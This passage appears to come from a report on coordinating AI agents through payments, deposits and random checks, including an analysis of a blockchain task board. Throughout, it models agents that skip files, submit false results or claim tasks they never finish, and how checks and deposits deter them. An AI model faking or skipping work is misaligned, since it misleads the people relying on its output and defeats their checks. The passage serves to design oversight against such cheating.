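A small random check can therefore be enough to discourage cheating, though it doesn't replace a search for false files. Suppose the payment for all 12 files depends on one file that the coordinator chooses at random after delivery. A worker that skips $k$ files saves $4k/12$, but loses the payment of 10 with probability $k/12$, for an expected loss of $10k/12$. Cheating doesn't pay for any $k$, as long as the check detects at least 40% of false files.

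Large deposits look attractive because they reduce the need for checks, but they punish honest workers when a check is wrong. If the check rejects a share $f$ of good work, the condition becomes

$$(p-f)\,(w+d) \ge c$$

With $f$ at 10% and a deposit of 10, the coordinator has to catch 30% of false results instead of 20%. An honest worker then gains $w-c-f(w+d)$ on average, which is 4 instead of 6. With a deposit above 50, honest workers would lose money on average and have no reason to take the task. If the check rejected 38% of good work, as the judging model in Park and Choi's experiment did, the limit on the deposit would fall to about 6.

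The condition fits markets where different owners supply agents and pay for their computing. It rarely fits agents inside one company's system, because they have no money and don't bear the cost of their work. The operator has to fix their instructions, training or task assignments instead. Even in a market, a deposit won't restart a hung process or give an agent an ability it lacks, though it may lead the owner to supply a better agent. o3's response to the sharing bonus suggests that some models react to payments described in a prompt. But the agents could also infer from the bonus that the experimenters wanted them to share, which may explain part of the effect.

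*Ledger-State Stigmergy* (Paredes García, 2026) describes a task board that runs on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain together. A program on the blockchain enforces the rules. Each task has a reward and a deadline and goes from "open" to "claimed" and then to "done" or "expired". To discourage agents from claiming tasks they never finish, the paper recommends a deposit and a timeout that automatically reverses the claim. It analyzes the design but includes no measurements.

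An agent that claims a task and submits nothing is easy to catch because it misses the deadline. It wouldn't have received the reward anyway, so only the risk of losing its deposit deters it, and the deposit has to exceed what the agent gains by keeping others from the task. False results are harder to catch. The program can run simple checks itself, but for a converted file it may have to rely on an outside verifier, and $p$ is then only as high as that verifier's detection rate.

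The board also needs someone to keep it up to date. A blockchain record changes only when someone pays a fee to change it, so an expired task can stay marked as open and agents can waste effort on it. Paredes García suggests building expiry into the program's rules or gradually lowering the reward for old tasks. Lowering the reward also reduces $w$, so the coordinator would need a larger deposit or better checks to keep the remaining workers honest.
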